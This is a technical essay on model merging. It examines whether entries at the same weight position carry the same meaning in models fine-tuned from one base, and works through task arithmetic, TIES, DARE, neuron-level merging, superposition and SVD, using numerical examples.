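# Whether the same weight position means the same thing in separately fine-tuned models, and what follows for editing them

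## Weight deltas, neurons and features

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It needs no further training, and the merged network takes no more compute to run than any one of the original networks. The networks nearly always start from the same pretrained model. For example, someone might train one copy of Llama or Qwen on legal questions and another on computer code, then merge the two to get a single model that can handle both. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes how merging went from a niche technique to an ordinary part of building language models within about two years.

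Copies of one model have weight matrices of the same shape, which lets many merging methods compare them number by number. Whether the comparison means anything depends on what a single weight does and how a network stores what it has learned.

### What one entry does, and what fine-tuning changes

A layer takes in a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ and puts out another list $y$:

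$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

The entry in row 5, column 9 therefore connects input coordinate 9 to output coordinate 5. If it equals 0.3, raising input 9 by one unit raises output 5 by 0.3, whatever the other inputs are. Row 5 contains all the weights that feed output 5, and column 9 contains all the weights applied to input 9.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller and more specific set of data. It usually moves each entry only slightly. Subtracting the base model's matrix from the fine-tuned one leaves just the movement:

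$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

Chaichana, Trachu and colleagues (2025), in *Decom-Renorm-Merge*, call this matrix a weight delta. Many other papers string the same numbers, for all layers together, into one long list and call it a task vector. That name goes back to Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, who showed why anyone would want to isolate the change: people can reuse it. The general formula, which also appears in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), is

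$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{base}} + \sum_t \lambda_t\,\Delta W^{(t)}$$

where $t$ runs over the tasks. A positive $\lambda_t$ adds what the model learned on task $t$, and a negative one takes it away.

Subtracting a delta can work surprisingly well. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small language model by today's standards, on toxic internet comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. They then subtracted the resulting delta from the original model. This reduced the original model's share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of prediction error) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random change of the same size left the toxic share at 4.8%, so the reduction depended on the delta's direction, not just its size.

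The addition experiments used eight image classifiers fine-tuned from the same base model. Adding the deltas of two tasks gave a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialists. Adding all eight deltas kept 91.2%. This approach is appealing when licences or privacy rules prevent data from being pooled for joint training, because the weights can still be shared.

The missing 8.8% is an example of what researchers call interference, the loss in performance on one task caused by the other tasks' deltas. Several popular methods try to reduce it entry by entry, for example by dropping the values closest to zero in each delta or those whose signs disagree across models.

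### Neurons and features

In everyday usage, any coordinate inside a network is a neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reserves the word for coordinates in a privileged basis, meaning one whose axes the architecture makes special, and this distinction matters for weights. If a layer passes a vector straight to the next matrix, one could rotate the vector and build the opposite rotation into that matrix without changing the network's behaviour, so coordinate 5 is no more special than any other direction. If the network first applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, this no longer works, because rotating before the function gives a different result from rotating after it. The coordinate axes then form a privileged basis.

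Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, carry information from block to block in a vector called the residual stream, whose axes have no special standing. Inside each MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, one matrix expands the signal, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate of the result, and a second matrix returns the signal to its original size. The coordinates between the two matrices are called neurons, and they do have special standing because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Each weight in these matrices connects a neuron to an axis of the residual stream, so only one end of it is a neuron. In the first matrix, the weight in row 5, column 9 carries input from axis 9 of the residual stream to neuron 5. In the second, the weight at the same position carries the output of neuron 9 to axis 5 of the stream.

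In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many units of Llama 3.1 8B are enough to reproduce its subject-verb agreement. They needed about a hundred times fewer neurons than coordinates of the block's output, and they suspect that the privileged basis is the reason.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents: that a text is in French, say, or that a picture contains a wheel. The usual model treats each feature as a direction in the activations, so that the hidden vector is a sum

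$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$$

in which $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ says how strongly the feature is present. This is a working assumption with a good deal of evidence behind it, and the notion itself remains loose. Elhage and colleagues weigh three definitions of a feature and settle, without much attachment, on a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

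Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) shows a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles, and one in GPT2-Medium that responds to both commas in lists and words such as "small" and "tired".

It is now less clear how much the neurons in current language models mix unrelated concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the neurons of Gemma 3 4B with features from a transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates an MLP block using a large dictionary of rarely active units. The neurons were clearly more mixed than the transcoder features over their whole range of activity, but about equally clean at their strongest activations.

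Some neurons also appear to mix meanings only because those meanings share a spelling. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) built sentence pairs around ambiguous words like "bank". In all nine models they tried, two sentences sharing a word form activated more of the same neurons than two sentences sharing a meaning. A neuron that fires for both kinds of bank may therefore be detecting the word. But when they corrected for this in GPT-2, only 6.5 to 10.4% of the neurons labelled polysemantic lost that label. They regard this as a lower bound, but most of the mixing remained after the correction.

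### Two reasons why a neuron can mix features

One explanation is that the network has more features than dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions holds at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) also requires, in its definition of superposition, that some decoder can recover the feature values from the hidden vector to a stated accuracy.

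For example, a model can represent three features in two dimensions by giving them directions of length one, 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the model projects the hidden vector onto that feature's direction and replaces any negative result with zero. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the projections are 1, −½ and −½, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, each of their projections is 1 − ½, so both read as half their true strength. If all three are present equally, their directions cancel and the hidden vector is zero, the same as when no feature is present. The scheme works well only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time and two are rarely present together.

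Elhage and colleagues found this trade-off in small networks trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When every feature was usually present, the networks represented the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, the networks represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Unlike these artificial features, real ones are related to each other. Prieto and colleagues trained similar networks on which words occur together in Wikipedia text and found that overlap can then help. Part of the signal for "December" leaks into "Christmas", which is useful because the two words often occur together.

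However the two neuron axes are placed in the plane of the three spokes, at least one neuron will respond to more than one feature. Superposition therefore makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in their long review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Suppose two features each lie along the axis of a different neuron, and both feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. With a suitable choice of signs, one neuron's activation becomes $f_1 + f_2$ and the other's becomes $f_1 - f_2$, both scaled by about 0.71. Both neurons are now polysemantic, but there is no superposition, because the feature directions are still perpendicular and rotating the axes back recovers each feature perfectly.

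Recording which inputs excite a neuron is not enough to distinguish rotated features from features in superposition, but the two call for different remedies. If features are rotated, a new set of perpendicular axes can give each one its own axis, but no such set exists under superposition because there are more features than axes. Any proposal to fix a comparison of weights by moving to better coordinates therefore depends on an assumption, stated or not, about which situation holds.

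Neurons can also become mixed in other ways. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list noise during training, which can lead a network to spread one feature redundantly over several neurons. Shi and colleagues describe networks with spare capacity in which random starting weights placed two features on the same neuron and training never separated them. They also report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the polysemanticity in a real trained model.

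### Taking a matrix apart

The standard tool for finding new axes for a matrix is the singular value decomposition, or SVD. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece picks out one direction in the input, multiplies the amount it finds there by a strength, the singular value, and sends the result along one direction in the output. The input directions of different pieces are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. Take a weight delta with two inputs and two outputs:

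$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\4.5&4.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-1.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The piece with the larger numbers responds to the sum of the two inputs and changes the outputs in the ratio 1 to 3, with a strength of about 6.7. The other responds to the difference between the inputs and changes the outputs in the ratio 3 to −1, with a strength of about 2.2. The stronger piece alone is the closest single-piece approximation to the delta. For large matrices, a modest number of pieces often captures most of the delta.

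LoRA, a very common way to fine-tune with little compute, imposes such a compact form from the start. It freezes the base matrix and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the weight delta. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner dimension of 16, it trains about 131,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

The small example also shows how little a single entry can reveal. The zero in the top right corner suggests that fine-tuning left the connection from input 2 to output 1 alone. In fact both pieces pass through that position, one adding 1.5 and the other subtracting it. The same holds in a matrix of any size, where the entry in row 5, column 9 is a sum over all pieces,

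$$\Delta W_{5,9} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_{k,5}\, v_{k,9}$$

with $\sigma_k$ the strength of piece $k$, $u_{k,5}$ the fifth coordinate of its output direction and $v_{k,9}$ the ninth of its input direction. Two deltas can reach the same total from quite different pieces. Chaichana and colleagues apply an SVD to several deltas jointly for this reason, and they object that existing merging methods often take it for granted that numbers at one position do the same job in every model.

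Suppose we fine-tune two copies of a base model, one on legal questions and the other on computer code, and the entry in row 5, column 9 of the same weight matrix rises by 0.02 in both. Does that change mean the same thing in each model?

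## The view that a shared starting point keeps positions comparable

Anyone who trims or averages deltas number by number assumes that the same weight position means the same thing in each fine-tuned model. That would be a bad assumption for two networks trained from scratch, and the reasons it fails there help explain why so many researchers accept it for copies of one base model.

### Networks trained from scratch

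The order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. If someone swaps neurons 5 and 9, along with all the weights that lead into and out of them, the network computes exactly what it did before. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, write this with a permutation matrix $P$, which reorders a list without changing its values. If $W_1$ leads into the hidden layer and $W_2$ leads out of it, the change

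$$W_1 \to P\,W_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2\,P^{\top}$$

has no effect on the output, because the nonlinear function treats every neuron alike and the second reordering undoes the first. A network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons each therefore has $(n!)^L$ equivalent versions, as Song and Zheng point out. A single layer of ten neurons already has 3.6 million.

Averaging two of these versions position by position can destroy the function they share. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons that computes $\max(x_1,0)-\max(x_2,0)$. Neuron 1 reads $x_1$, neuron 2 reads $x_2$, and their output weights are 1 and −1. Swapping the neurons along with their weights leaves the function unchanged, but the output weights are now −1 and 1. The average of the two networks has output weights of 0 and 0, so it returns zero for every input.

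Some internal spaces allow more than reordering. In an attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, each head computes a query vector and a key vector for every word and scores pairs of words by their inner products. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) describes the resulting freedom. For any invertible matrix $R$, the change

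$$(W_Q,\,W_K)\to(W_Q R,\;W_K R^{-\top})$$

leaves the product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ as it was, and with it every score. The matrices that carry a head's output have a similar freedom. The coordinates inside a head can therefore be mixed, stretched and rotated at will, and an entry's position there is even more a matter of chance.

The residual stream also allows rotation, and *Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, 2026) tested whether separate training runs end up rotated relative to each other. The test used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. McCann took nine copies of Pythia-70m, a very small language model, trained from different random seeds, and applied the SAE of one copy to the activations of the others. From the second block onward, its average reconstruction was always worse than guessing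 the mean activation. After a single fitted rotation for each pair of copies and each layer, the same SAE explained 85 to 99% of the variance. The fitted rotations looked uniformly random, and the nearest pure reordering of coordinates was hardly closer to them than no change.

McCann's post reports that the SAEs' dictionary directions match across seeds with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation unless the directions were compared after alignment or the SAEs started from the same random numbers. McCann also notes that nobody has run the test on models of ten billion parameters or more. Still, the failure without rotation and the recovery with it are what one would expect if the axes of the space have no special status.

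If the order of neurons is the only obstacle, one can try reordering them to match. The best-known method, Git Re-Basin by Ainsworth and colleagues, looks for the ordering of one network's neurons that makes its weight matrices as similar as possible to the other's. Khan, Nief and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep Model Merging* that finding the best ordering is computationally intractable, so the method improves the ordering one layer at a time while holding the other layers fixed. It then averages the two networks in the usual way.

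Researchers measure the loss barrier between two networks by moving in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and recording how far the loss, or the error rate, rises above the level expected from the two ends. Networks with almost no barrier between them are linearly connected. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of image classifiers independently on the same small dataset. The error barrier between them was around 70 percentage points, and reordering the neurons of one network cut it to between 3 and 8.

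Matching works much less well when the two networks have learned different things, because reordering neurons cannot help where one network has no counterpart for what the other has learned. Stoica, Bolya and colleagues (2023), in *ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training*, trained image classifiers from scratch on separate sets of 200 categories, where each reached about 72% accuracy on its own set. Direct averaging gave 0.6%, which is chance level, and Git Re-Basin gave 5.5%. Their own method, ZipIt, compares the activations of all neurons in both networks and averages the most similar pairs, including pairs within the same network, so a neuron for dog ears need not be averaged with an unrelated neuron for bird wings. ZipIt reached only 13.5% when it merged every layer, but 69.9% when it merged the first 10 of 50 layers and kept separate copies of the rest.

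### What a common base changes

Models fine-tuned from the same base start with their neurons in the same order. According to Song and Zheng, the pretrained starting point "anchors each hidden unit to a specific functional role", so changes at the same position in different models are related in meaning. They conclude that a shared start avoids the ordering problem altogether. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), makes the same distinction, with neuron alignment needed for networks with different starting points and work on task vectors needed for models fine-tuned from one base. Stoica and colleagues, who built a matching method, also say that two models from one checkpoint can be merged by simple interpolation.

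Two models fine-tuned from the same starting point cannot have swapped neurons if each model's weights moved only a short distance. If two neurons have incoming weight vectors of length 1 that are roughly perpendicular, one would have to move a distance of about 1.4 to take over the other's role. A neuron that fine-tuning moves by only 0.05 still has a cosine similarity of about 0.999 to its original vector. *NeuronMerge* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same figure as the highest similarity between neurons before and after fine-tuning.

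Experiments by Sharma and colleagues come close to a direct test of whether siblings share an ordering. They trained a network for a while, copied it, and continued training the copies on the same data in different orders. Copies made before about the fifth pass through the data ended up with a barrier between them, and later copies did not. Identical random weights therefore weren't enough at this size, and the shared start had to be a network that had already learned something. The researchers also found a reordering of neurons that matched two independently trained parent networks at the end of training. The same reordering matched the parents' copies without further fitting, which it would not have done if the copies had shuffled their neurons after separating from their parents. All of these networks learned the same ten image categories, so the experiments can't show whether fine-tuning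 on law and on computer code would preserve the ordering equally well.

The more common evidence is that averages of siblings work. Ilharco and colleagues' pairs of image classifiers are one example among many. Song and Zheng offer a bound that helps to explain such results. If $\bar\theta$ is the average of two models' weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and the slope of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, then

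$$\mathcal{L}(\bar\theta)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big)\;\le\;\tfrac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2 .$$

Siblings lie close together, so the right-hand side is small and averaging them can do little harm.

I'd be careful with this evidence, though.

If the changes were small, the bound would hold even if entries at the same position were unrelated. Low barriers can also arise without any matching. Ito and colleagues describe independently trained networks, some with 8,192 neurons per hidden layer, that are connected by a straight line of low loss without any reordering, once the scale of the final outputs is corrected. In such wide networks, each model's weights produce little output when applied to the other's activations, so the two computations run side by side in the merged network. The shared-order view predicts that averaging will be harmless,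 but a harmless average doesn't prove that view.

A common base also doesn't guarantee a good merge. Averages of several fine-tuned versions of one model, called *model soups*, sometimes perform worse than the best model in them. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) examines models fine-tuned on one image dataset with different training settings. Averaging worked when the models' deltas pointed in similar directions and failed when the deltas conflicted. Selecting models by this similarity did about as well as selecting them by accuracy on held-out data. Computing the similarity involves multiplying the entries at matching positions and adding up the products, so its success suggests that the models share a coordinate system. It is weaker evidence about single entries, because rotating the axes of both models in the same way would leave the similarity unchanged.

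Limited evidence suggests that long training can also rotate the coordinates of a single model. McCann compared an early checkpoint of one Pythia-70m run with the final one and found that a sparse autoencoder trained on one failed on the other until a rotation aligned them. This rotation was about half as far from the identity as the rotations between models trained from different seeds. McCann stresses that the result covers only one layer of one run, and the two checkpoints span nearly all of pretraining. Fine-tuning is usually far shorter, but the result gives some reason to check very long or aggressive fine-tuning runs for such a rotation before merging them.

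Some engineers check that positions correspond before merging models. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter language model whose developers averaged two checkpoints of the same lineage. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that its layers contain many alternative MLP blocks. Despite the shared lineage, the two files could store equivalent blocks in different layouts, so the developers converted both to one layout, measured the cosine similarity of the corresponding matrices, and set the merge to stop if the match was weak or ambiguous.

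### Three ways to edit by position

The simplest method is task arithmetic, the scaled addition of deltas that Ilharco and colleagues introduced. Its accuracy depends a good deal on the scaling coefficient $\lambda$. In *To See a World in a Spark of Neuron*, Fang, Du and colleagues (2025) merged seven fine-tuned versions of the language model T5-Large. Average accuracy was 59.7% with $\lambda$ fixed at 1 and 74.6% with $\lambda$ tuned on validation data.

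Although task arithmetic adds numbers position by position, it never compares them. The sum of two deltas acts on an input $x$ as the two deltas would separately:

$$(\Delta W^{(A)}+\Delta W^{(B)})\,x=\Delta W^{(A)}x+\Delta W^{(B)}x .$$

The method thus requires the siblings to use the same coordinates, but no single entry has to mean anything by itself.

TIES-Merging, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, asks more of each position. It has three steps:

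1. **Trim.** In each delta, keep the entries with the largest absolute values, typically 20% of them, and set the others to zero.
2. **Elect signs.** At each position, add up the remaining entries across models. The sign of the total wins.
3. **Average disjointly.** At each position, average only the nonzero entries that have the winning sign.

The result, multiplied by a coefficient, goes onto the base model. Here is the procedure for two deltas of six entries, keeping three entries of each:

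| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta A | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Delta B | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| A after trimming | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| B after trimming | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | − | none | − | none |
| TIES result | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.05 |

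At position 2, a plain average would dilute B's large change with A's small one, while TIES keeps B's change at full size. This is the method's main advantage when there are many models, because averaging across eight tasks would shrink a change that matters to only one of them to an eighth of its size.

At position 3, model A has 0.5 and model B has −0.9, so TIES treats the two entries as conflicting and deletes A's. This assumes that both entries adjust the same connection for the same purpose. If they belong to unrelated features, the deletion harms A's performance on its task without resolving a real conflict. The trimming step also assumes that small entries within each model are unimportant.

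DARE, by Yu and colleagues (2024), sets each entry of a delta to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the remaining entries by $1/(1-p)$. With $p=0.9$, an entry of 0.02 has a one in ten chance of becoming 0.2 and otherwise becomes zero, so its expected value is still 0.02. A layer's output sums contributions from many inputs, so their random errors largely cancel. Khan and colleagues note that in some cases DARE can remove 90 to 99% of the entries while preserving what the model learned in fine-tuning.

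DARE helps with merging because it removes most entries from each delta, so the deltas seldom overlap. If two deltas each keep a random tenth of their entries, both keep a given position only 1% of the time. DARE doesn't check whether two entries agree or favor large entries over small ones, so it relies much less than TIES on what positions mean, even though it also works on individual entries.

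### Treating the whole neuron as the unit

The view that positions stay comparable doesn't require every individual weight to keep its meaning. Neurons more plausibly have a stable identity because their axes are privileged, and two methods from 2025 build on this.

NeuroMerging, by Fang and colleagues, treats the weights leading into a neuron as one vector and splits the change from fine-tuning into two parts. One part is parallel to the neuron's original weights and makes it more or less sensitive to the pattern it already detects. The other part is perpendicular and makes it respond to inputs it used to ignore. For example, if a neuron has weights (3, 4) and fine-tuning adds (1, 0.5), the parallel part is (0.6, 0.8), a 20% increase in sensitivity, and the perpendicular part is (0.4, −0.3).

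Fang and colleagues tested whether the parallel or the perpendicular parts of the deltas matter by removing each in turn from fine-tuned T5-Large models. With only the perpendicular parts, average accuracy on the seven tasks was 88.0%, the same as with the full deltas. With only the parallel parts, it was 52.7%, about the level of the model before fine-tuning. This gap is less surprising given that a neuron with a thousand inputs has one parallel direction and 999 perpendicular ones, so nearly all of a typical delta will be perpendicular.

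To merge models, the method first trims each delta as TIES does. For each neuron, it then applies an SVD to the perpendicular parts from all tasks, which gives at most one direction per task. It expresses each task's change in terms of these directions, then applies sign election and disjoint averaging. The method either puts the parallel parts through the same procedure without an SVD or drops them.

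Fang and colleagues report these average scores, with settings tuned on validation data for the T5 and image models. PCB-Merging is another method that weighs entries individually.

| Method | T5-Large, 7 language tasks | ViT-L/14, 8 image tasks | Llama-2-7B, 3 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuned models | 88.0 | 94.2 | 40.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 74.6 | 84.5 | 30.4 |
| TIES-Merging | 79.5 | 86.0 | 34.3 |
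| PCB-Merging | 81.0 | 87.5 | 35.1 |
| NeuroMerging | 82.2 | 88.3 | 36.0 |

NeuroMerging has the highest score in every column, about one point above PCB-Merging and about two above TIES. On Llama-2-7B, its lead over PCB-Merging came entirely from mathematics, and its scores for Chinese and code were slightly lower. In a separate comparison on T5-Large, sign election followed by averaging scored 82.2%, compared with 79.7% for averaging without the election. Voting on signs seems to help, at least when the vote is on directions within a neuron rather than on raw entries.

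Fang and colleagues use "neuron" broadly, counting nearly all weights as neuronal except for parameters such as biases and normalisation weights. They include rows whose outputs go straight into the residual stream, where the axes are not privileged.

In NeuronMerge, Gu and colleagues classified only the neurons inside MLP blocks, according to the type of text each one responded to. They ran 1,200 texts through the base model, 300 each of general writing, mathematics, code and Chinese-English translation. For every neuron, they found the ten texts that activated it most and labelled it with the most common type among them. They then applied these labels to the same positions in every model fine-tuned from that base, which only makes sense if neurons keep their roles during fine-tuning.

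Unexpectedly, the method merges the deltas of general neurons but discards those of neurons labelled as mathematics, code or translation, which stay at their base values. It merges attention layers and embeddings with DARE or another existing method. When it used DARE for these, merging three specialists based on Qwen2.5-7B gave an average score of 76.8, compared with 76.1 for DARE alone, 75.4 for task arithmetic and 76.6 for the separate specialists. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 59.9, compared with 58.3 for DARE, 59.0 for task arithmetic and 60.5 for the specialists.

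These margins are small. In one comparison, NeuronMerge scored 62.8 on the coding test HumanEval and task arithmetic scored 61.6, a difference of two problems out of 164. A control experiment is more informative. When Gu and colleagues randomly assigned neurons to groups of the same sizes and discarded deltas based on those groups, the average score for mathematics and code fell from 70.8 to 68.4, below plain task arithmetic at 69.7. Labels from the base model therefore provide useful information about the same positions in models fine-tuned from it.

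However, the results may not show quite what the method's name suggests. Keeping or merging the specialists' deltas for mathematics and code neurons gave scores within a point of those from discarding them. These neurons may already do their job in the base model and need little change, in which case the labels mainly identify deltas that are safe to discard. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that labels based on the ten texts that activate a neuron most strongly can miss subtler functions. This is a particular risk for polysemantic neurons, which have more than one function.

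## The argument that the same position can carry different features

TIES-Merging and the methods derived from it assume that two entries at the same position adjust the same thing. Chaichana and colleagues doubt this even for models fine-tuned from one base. They argue that fine-tuning can rearrange the features inside the weights, though they accept that such models stay close to the base and therefore look straightforward to merge. If they are right, the entry in row 5, column 9 could rise by 0.02 in both the legal model and the code model for unrelated reasons.

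### The premises

What a weight does depends on the activations it multiplies, and fine-tuning changes those activations. Suppose a weight multiplies coordinate 9 of an earlier layer's output. Fine-tuning on legal texts makes that coordinate respond slightly to Latin phrases, while fine-tuning on code makes it respond slightly to indentation. Increasing the weight then passes on some signal about Latin phrases in one model and about indentation in the other. Chaichana and colleagues call this a change in contextualization. Some change of this kind is almost inevitable, but they don't estimate its size. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues which suggests that the change is at least orderly, in that a merged model's features at each layer are roughly a linear combination of the original models' features.

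The argument also assumes that different weights can compute the same function. For infinitely wide networks, theory predicts a definite path for the function during training. Chaichana and colleagues point out that this path doesn't fix a unique set of weights, and they conclude that sibling models can end up with similar features in different arrangements. The infinite-width theory gives weak support for this conclusion, because each weight hardly moves in that limit, so neurons can't change places. Even if an equivalent arrangement exists, a short fine-tuning run may not reach it.

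The last premise is that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron can carry several features. Chaichana and colleagues reason that researchers therefore have to decompose weight deltas before they can interpret or compare them.

Chaichana and colleagues conclude that entries at the same position "do not necessarily encode consistent semantics or functionalities", and that this invalidates trimming and sign election on raw entries. The second claim is too strong. If entries might differ in meaning, people should check before editing them, but the edits could still work well on average. The hypothesis the researchers go on to test is even stronger, that weight deltas *must* first be decomposed into a shared space.

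### Drift and mixing

The argument conflates two problems, which can be called drift and mixing. Drift means that neuron 5 has a different function in each fine-tuned model. Mixing means that neuron 5 combines several features in the same way in every model, so a change to one of its weights could serve any of them. Changed activations and equivalent arrangements are reasons to expect drift, while polysemanticity is a reason to expect mixing. A neuron can be highly polysemantic without having drifted.

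If neurons have drifted, the models no longer share coordinates, and even plain addition puts part of one model's change in the wrong place. Someone would have to realign the models first, for example by reordering their neurons. If neurons are merely mixed, the coordinates still match, and only operations that treat each entry separately are at risk. Finding better axes for all the models at once might help in that case.

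The method that Chaichana and colleagues propose applies one SVD to all the deltas, stacked side by side. This can help with mixing but not with drift, because the stacking itself assumes that output coordinate 5 means the same thing in every model. (A variant stacks the deltas vertically and assumes the same about the inputs.)

In an extreme case of drift, both models learn to add the same feature, but model A now represents it along coordinate 1 and model B along coordinate 2. Their deltas are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular and equally long. Any pair of perpendicular axes therefore fits them equally well, and there is no way to tell from the numbers that they represent the same feature. If fine-tuning rearranged features this much, the method would compute its shared basis from mismatched coordinates.

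### The studies cited for drift

Chaichana and colleagues cite seven works to support the claim that fine-tuning can rearrange features. At least five of them concern networks that didn't share a starting point.

Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random weights. They ran a sample of training images through both networks and matched the neurons one-to-one so that their activations correlated as closely as possible. They then searched for a curved path between the two networks along which accuracy stays high. For a small ten-layer network on the Tiny ImageNet dataset, the lowest accuracy along the path was 30.0% without the matching and 33.7% with it, compared with 34.2% for the networks at the ends.

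Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, also worked with independently trained networks. After reordering neurons, they connected two image classifiers by a straight line with no rise in loss, but they also give a counterexample to the claim that reordering is always enough. Stoica and colleagues describe two more of the seven, by Entezari and colleagues and by Jordan and colleagues, as work on differently initialized models. They describe their own method, ZipIt, in the same way.

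These studies are good evidence that separate training runs put similar features in different orders, but weak evidence about copies of one pretrained model, whose neurons start in the same order. One paper that Chaichana and colleagues cite for another purpose suggests that such copies keep that order. Khan and colleagues report that Jin and colleagues, who developed the merging method RegMean, found no sign of reordering between models fine-tuned from one base.

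The kind of layer matters too. A network can't reorder its MLP neurons in small steps that each leave its behaviour unchanged, because two neurons either swap places or they don't. But an attention head's coordinates can change by tiny amounts without affecting what the head computes, so two siblings could drift slightly apart there. This could matter for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model that Chaichana and colleagues merged, because they fine-tuned only its attention layers.

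### From mixed neurons to ambiguous entries

The evidence for mixing is better. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) treats mixing as settled and describes task vectors as highly superposed mixtures of components with different meanings. But most of the underlying evidence comes from activations, and applying it to weight changes requires a further inference. The neuron mentioned earlier responds to both dog noses and metal poles. If two models have both changed only how it detects dog noses, their entries for that neuron are still comparable, but the comparison is misleading if they have changed different features that share the neuron.

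*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that neurons with a single meaning can occur in the same layer as polysemantic ones, and that they may represent the network's most important or frequent features. In an appendix, Chaichana and colleagues mention a similar result by Scherlis and colleagues. Entry-wise edits should be safer at such neurons, but the skills that people add by fine-tuning may well depend on rarer features, which are more likely to share a neuron.

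Even if every neuron represented a single feature, individual weights would still normally affect several. An MLP weight connects a neuron to a coordinate of the residual stream, and an attention weight doesn't connect to a neuron at all. The residual stream's axes aren't special, so there is no particular reason for a feature to lie along just one of them. Changing how the model reads or writes a feature therefore normally means changing many weights, each of which also affects other features.

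### Three features in two coordinates

A small example shows how this can mislead an entry-wise edit. Suppose a layer represents three features in two output coordinates, along directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1=(1,\,0),\qquad f_2=(-0.5,\,0.866),\qquad f_3=(-0.5,\,-0.866)$$

The layer has a single input, so its weight delta has only two entries. Fine-tuning on task A makes the input add one unit of $f_2$. Fine-tuning on task B makes it subtract half a unit of $f_1$:

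$$\Delta_A=f_2=(-0.5,\,0.866),\qquad \Delta_B=-\tfrac12 f_1=(-0.5,\,0)$$

Both deltas have −0.5 as their first entry. In model A this is part of adding $f_2$, and in model B it is the entire weakening of $f_1$. The entry is ambiguous even though both models use the same three directions, which have not drifted. Someone who compared only position 1 would conclude that the models agree perfectly.

The table lists each delta's effect on the three features. As before, a feature's reading is the projection onto its direction, taken here before the nonlinear step that removes negative values.

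| Delta | Entries | Change in $f_1$ | Change in $f_2$ | Change in $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | (−0.5, 0.866) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Task A after trimming | (0, 0.866) | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Task B | (−0.5, 0) | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tasks A and B added | (−1, 0.866) | −1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

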